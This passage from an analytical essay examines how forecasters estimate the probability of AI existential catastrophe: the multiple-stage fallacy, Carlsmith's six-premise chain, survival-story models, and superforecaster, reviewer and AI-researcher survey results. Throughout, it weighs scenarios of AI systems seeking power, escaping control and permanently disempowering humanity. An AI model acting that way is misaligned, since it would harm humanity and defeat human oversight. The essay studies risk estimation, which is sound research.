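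Using more premises does not necessarily give a better answer. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives about 5%, as his six-premise version does. Soares put the same three at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. When he quickly estimated all six, he got 69%, which is eight percentage points lower, a small difference compared with the gap between the two men. Both comparisons are weak tests, because both men knew their earlier answers and Carlsmith had deliberately made his versions agree.

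Each premise's probability must also stay conditional on the earlier premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats Carlsmith's chain as a leading version of the argument but restates each premise as a claim on its own. This is reasonable for challenging the reasons to believe that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, but it would badly distort a calculation. If each premise can be true only when the earlier ones are, the unconditional probabilities are the figures in the right-hand column of Carlsmith's table, which fall from 65% to 5.1%. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 38,000 instead of 5.1%.

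The bias came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways in which humanity might avoid the catastrophe it predicts:

| Way of avoiding catastrophe, if the ones above it fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
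| Better safety methods work | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. An alignment researcher objected in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was another case of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already replied to that charge, saying that people also err in the other direction by committing the conjunction fallacy, which he described as failing to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs. Strictly speaking, he was describing overestimating a chain, which people can do without committing the conjunction fallacy.

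The blogger is right that people make this mistake. A reader who started from a 30% chance of failure, the lowest in the list, and moved halfway to 2.6% would put the risk at 16%. But the bias is not evidence for the 2.6% itself, because the blogger calculated that figure. If ordinary training failed, better methods might well fail for the same reasons. Lowering the chance that those methods work from 70% to 40% doubles the risk to 5.2%. The blogger also gave an 8% chance to catastrophe through human misuse, so his chain covers the smaller part of the risk he estimates.

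His critic offered a parallel example in which dividing a risk into stages makes the estimate too high. Someone could divide the next century into years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because nobody knows much about a year like 2093. That implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. The mistake is to keep using 99% after decades of survival, which would be good evidence that the danger was small. If the yearly risk were equally likely to be 2% or zero, it would still average 1% at the start, but the risk over the century would be 43%.

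### Survival stories

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes in its abstract that debates about AI risk usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse this by asking which of their four safeguards would save us. They think it is unfair to expect every detail of a destruction story to be defended when survival stories can be just as speculative.

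Their approach also turns modest differences of opinion into very different risk estimates. A pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working gets a 66% risk, while an optimist who gives each one 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of destruction. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues also misstate the range of risk when each safeguard has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. It runs from 32% to 81%, but they give the lower figure as 24%.

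People who heard about the four safeguards without doing the arithmetic would probably overestimate the risk. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the correct chance of survival is 93.75%. Someone who started from 50% and moved halfway to that figure would estimate 72%, which implies a risk of 28%, more than four times the correct 6.25%.

The calculation may be too optimistic. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that a person with no reason to favour either outcome at any layer should put the probability of doom higher than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to each other. Cappelen and colleagues recognise one such connection, which is that an AI in conflict with humanity would also be harder to control. If failed alignment cut the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%.

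A list of safeguards can also be incomplete. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems. Some escape control completely, but if one tried to take over, others might stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight, but Dung thinks people would be unlikely to consider it when estimating the chance of oversight. He also thinks that adding a category for "other survival stories" would not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of. The fault-tree experiments support him, since people greatly underestimated "all other problems" when the diagram left out major causes.

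Dung concludes from this that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk. Stories of destruction such as Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they miss other ways for a catastrophe to happen. He recommends using both. These bounds hold only if the probabilities within each story are right. A forecaster who gives a safeguard a 90% chance of working when the true chance is 50% can easily get an "upper bound" below the true risk.

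Dung suggests a check for errors of this kind. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. Carlsmith's lower bound of 5% is about 500 times the optimist's upper bound of 0.01%, even though Carlsmith's forecast stops at 2070 and Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, because Carlsmith counts the permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues do not count a loss of political control if people keep their personal autonomy. The rest must come from the probabilities that the optimist or Carlsmith gave to the individual stages.

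## What actual AI risk forecasts show

More than thirty people have estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. If they judge AI risk the way Fischhoff's participants judged spinners, their estimates for the whole chain should be higher than the product of their estimates for the individual premises.

Most of these forecasts are at least three years old, and expectations about the pace of AI have changed a great deal since, so they are better evidence of how people judge a chain than of how high the risk is now. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, gave a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2043. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" came out in November 2026. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless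 there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, the author who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

### Superforecasters and the six premises

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom were also AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Each worked alone, with a questionnaire much like the one Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had answered. The earlier questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, opens with a question about whether the report's framing makes sense, followed by a request for a summary of its main argument. The forecasters had therefore thought about the chain before they gave any overall figure.

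They estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and then the chance of an existential catastrophe. Good Judgment later moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, more superforecasters joined, and everyone could make final changes in May 2023. The table gives the medians:

| | September 2022, working alone | May 2023, after discussion |
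|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable to build | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of these medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median overall estimate** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

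In the right-hand column, the overall estimate is about five times the product, which fits the bias, but in the first round it was only a third of the product. A general tendency to overestimate chains would not explain a gap that changes direction.

Medians can produce gaps of both kinds even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge a chain of two stages. One gives the stages 80% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 80%, and the third gives both 80%. The median for each stage is 80%, so the product of the medians is 64%, although two of the three people think the chain has an 8% chance. If the third person instead gives both stages 10%, the product of the medians falls to 1%, but the median of the three people's individual products is still 8%.

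The forecasters' individual answers are more informative. Good Judgment asked them about the multiple-stage fallacy, specifically whether the product of their stage estimates differed much from the figure they would have given for the whole chain, and if so, in which direction. The public spreadsheet of results omits their answers, which are part of the written reviews, and four of the 21 forecasters kept their reviews private. But the spreadsheet does allow a comparison of each person's first-round estimates.

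Seventeen people gave six usable stage estimates and a single overall figure. For 13 of them, the overall figure matches the product of the six almost exactly, so they seem to have multiplied. These are the other four:

| Forecaster | Product of own stage estimates | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

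Three of the four forecasters gave the whole chain a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for its stages, as the experiments on chains would predict. In the two cases with the largest gaps, though, the overall estimate is the same as the forecaster's estimate for the fifth premise, the permanent loss of human power. These two forecasters may have used their estimate for one stage as their estimate for the whole chain, which would be an extreme case of the bias. Or they may have misread the fifth question and given the overall chance of losing power, rather than the chance if the earlier premises hold. In that case their products are too low, and their overall estimates may be what they believed.

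### Explaining 0.2% and 1%

The spreadsheet has no individual figures for the final round, so it doesn't show how many people were still multiplying in May 2023. Using medians could explain the whole gap between 0.2% and 1%.

The size of the gap is also consistent with overestimating the probability of a chain. Fischhoff's coherent participants gave chains with a 0.2% chance a probability of 1.5% on average. But this explanation only works if the superforecasters judged the whole chain separately, and most of them apparently didn't in the first round.

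The gap could also mean that the stage estimates are too low. The superforecasters' figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's, but their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. People who shade every estimate downwards would not produce this pattern. Contrary to what Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy would suggest, the superforecasters did not avoid extreme probabilities. In the first round, eight of the 21 gave at least one premise a chance of 1% or less, and four gave at least one premise 100%.

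It is harder to rule out that some forecasters estimated later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones had happened. One forecaster gave only a 0.1% chance that AI systems which had already done over $1 trillion of damage would go on to take power from humanity permanently. Someone who had lived through such damage might be much less sure. But a forecaster can also have considered reasons for a low figure. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily in most circumstances, partly with help from other AI.

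Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, instead of 40%, the product of their medians would have been 0.5%.

The overall estimate was supposed to be the chance that all six premises were true, so routes outside them should not affect it. But some people may have included other routes, because the spreadsheet's column heading is simply "existential catastrophe". Including them would have added 5–10 percentage points to Lifland's estimate, since he gave 30% to Carlsmith's chain and 35–40% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

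### What the 6% refers to

The superforecasters also answered a separate question about the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control of it will cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Their median answer was 6%, which is not a second estimate of Carlsmith's chain.

They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying the two medians gives 2.4%, which is closer to the 1% they gave Carlsmith's chain. The question also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and does not require $1 trillion of damage along the way.

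A later deadline can by itself raise a risk estimate considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the results of a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts that ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 2.13% chance by 2100, nearly three times as high.

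### The reviewers' estimates

Before the superforecasters, Carlsmith had collected reviews from twelve other people, most of them philosophers and AI researchers. Nine of them gave all six figures:

| Reviewer | Build | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
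| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
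| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

The other three, who did not fill in all six, ranged from below 0.001% to above 77%.

Here too, nearly all the overall estimates are products of the stage estimates. The one clear exception is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. He put the overall risk 21 percentage points above the product of his own stage estimates. He may have done so because he thought those estimates were too low, or because he overestimated the probability of the whole chain.

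An essay on the multiple-stage fallacy suggests that someone who doubts one premise may tend to doubt the others for the same underlying reasons, which makes conditioning harder. To test this on the reviewers' estimates, its author converted the probabilities to log-odds and correlated the estimates for each of the 15 pairs of stages. Enough of the correlations were positive to pass a standard significance test, but he said the result deserved almost no trust because the 15 correlations are not independent.

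The sample is also small, with only nine reviewers in the table. Ten of the 15 correlations are positive. Without David Thorstad, whose figures are the most extreme, four correlations change sign and 12 are positive. The correlation between the third and fifth premises is the strongest, at 0.93 with Thorstad and 0.79 without him.

The correlation suggests that a reviewer's errors may not cancel out. Even a strong positive correlation would not show that anyone had conditioned badly, because someone who is optimistic at every stage may be right each time.

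### Mixing the forecasts at random

Another analysis of Carlsmith's chain, entered in a 2022 essay contest, reached a surprisingly low figure. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund that ran the contest, estimated the risk at 15%, given AGI. The essay drew on its own survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Taken at face value, the survey answers implied an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe.

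The author then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5%. The author summarized the forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which was about 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because a high estimate cannot cancel a low one. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% does not change that. The author borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that intuition had misled people who thought only about averages.

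The arithmetic is right, but 1.6% is not the overall chance of catastrophe that it implies. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 35%, the overall chance is the ordinary average, 18%, while the geometric mean of the odds would give 7%. The author acknowledged that the ordinary average of the 5,000 artificial forecasts stayed close to the Future Fund's figure. He found wide disagreement, with a few very high estimates raising the average.

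Drawing the answers separately also breaks the links between them. An artificial forecast might combine Kokotajlo's view of how soon AI will arrive with Thorstad's view of how hard it will be to make safe, though neither holds both views. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives an average of 11%. Mixing the same answers at random across reviewers would be expected to lower that average to 5.6%.

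Critics also objected that any long chain of uncertain stages will produce a low probability. Six numbers picked at random between 10% and 90% have an average product of 1.6%, whatever they describe. The author replied that people who believe in many routes to catastrophe should publish their own model instead of calling chains biased. That is a fair challenge, but in making it the author concedes that the result depends on Carlsmith's chain being the right model.

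### How wording changes the answer

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They gave different researchers different versions of a question about automation. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation.

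An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The table shows when each survey put the chance at 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away.

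Both events are chains, since AI has to be able to do every task or every occupation. But the people who judged occupations first estimated dates for four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. That would have drawn their attention to the slowest part of the chain, which limits how soon the whole chain can finish. The others had no such prompt and may have pictured a typical task. On this reading, the task group gave an earlier date because they overestimated the probability of the whole chain, which the occupation group avoided by considering its slowest part.

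Another result in the survey supports that reading. The researchers expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years later than their date for *every* task. (AI proved much faster: Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one of these problems.)

Grace and colleagues list other possible causes. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. The date for every task also depended on the form of the answer. It was 34 years away when people gave a probability for a set year, and 17 years away when they gave a year for a set probability.

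The questions about extinction are closer to a test of how people judge routes. Each researcher who got one of these questions saw only one of three versions:

| What causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
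| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Naming one route seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. If the people asked the broad question had thought of every route, including that one, their answer would have been at least as high. The result therefore suggests that people neglect routes when they judge AI risk as a whole, although it can't show whether 5% or 10% is closer to the truth.

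The same survey asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, ranging from good to bad. They gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of only 9%. They had to assume that such AI would exist, which should have made the figure higher than 16.2%, not lower. As in the experiments on lists, an outcome gets a lower probability when people have to divide 100% among the alternatives.

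Wording had by far its largest effect on members of the public. According to Grace and colleagues, Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways in a 2023 study and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. Six full orders of magnitude is the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50 million. The low answers came from people who gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing the odds of other unlikely events, such as an asteroid strike, and the high answers came from people who gave percentages.

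The new wording changed two things at once, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of an asteroid strike, 1 in 100 looks enormous. But the examples also act as anchors, so a person who answers "1 in 10 million" may only mean that AI seems less likely than an asteroid to kill everyone. Grace and colleagues think their own participants would be less affected, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

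Forecasters can be influenced by anchors too. One participant in the 2022 tournament, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above 10%. The question's background notes had quoted two published estimates of about 10%.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have quickly come to see the first of Carlsmith's premises as more plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the newest large panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happens. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2023, the superforecasters working on Carlsmith's report had given a 40% chance by 2070. The two groups used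 different definitions of AGI, so the 23-year shift is only approximate.

Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The expert panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

If the superforecasters expected the systems earlier and raised only the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, from 80% to 100%, the product of their medians would rise only from 0.21% to 0.26%. But the later premises share the 2070 deadline. If the systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2060, there are forty years for something to go wrong instead of ten, so a forecaster who now expects them sooner should reconsider the later probabilities too.

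It can be hard to tell what forecasters are estimating, as a 2025 panel forecast shows. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. Read literally, the scenario requires all of these events, so 23% could be the usual overestimate for a chain. But a critic pointed out that the experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for events. Someone could be sure both that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that another scenario would be more popular.

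Some disagreements about AI risk are far too large for wording to explain. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI discussed and answered the same question about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

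### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to judge AI risk either as a chain of events or as an event with many routes. The three extinction questions come closest, but they differ in how much of the danger they specify, not in whether every condition has to hold or only one.

The experiment would be harder to design than the ones with marbles. Restating Carlsmith's premises as safeguards would not be enough because, as Soares pointed out, the structure stays the same. To change the structure, researchers would have to give one group a list of steps to catastrophe and another a list of steps to survival. These lists contain different information, so the groups could have good reasons to give different estimates.

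Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each person's own estimates. Each person would estimate the probability of the whole event before seeing any list, estimate it again after reading one, and only then estimate the stages. Researchers could then check whether people in the first group put the probability of catastrophe above the product of their own stage estimates, and whether people in the second group did the same for survival. The order matters because the superforecasters and reviewers worked through the stages first, and most of them then appear to have given the product as their overall estimate.
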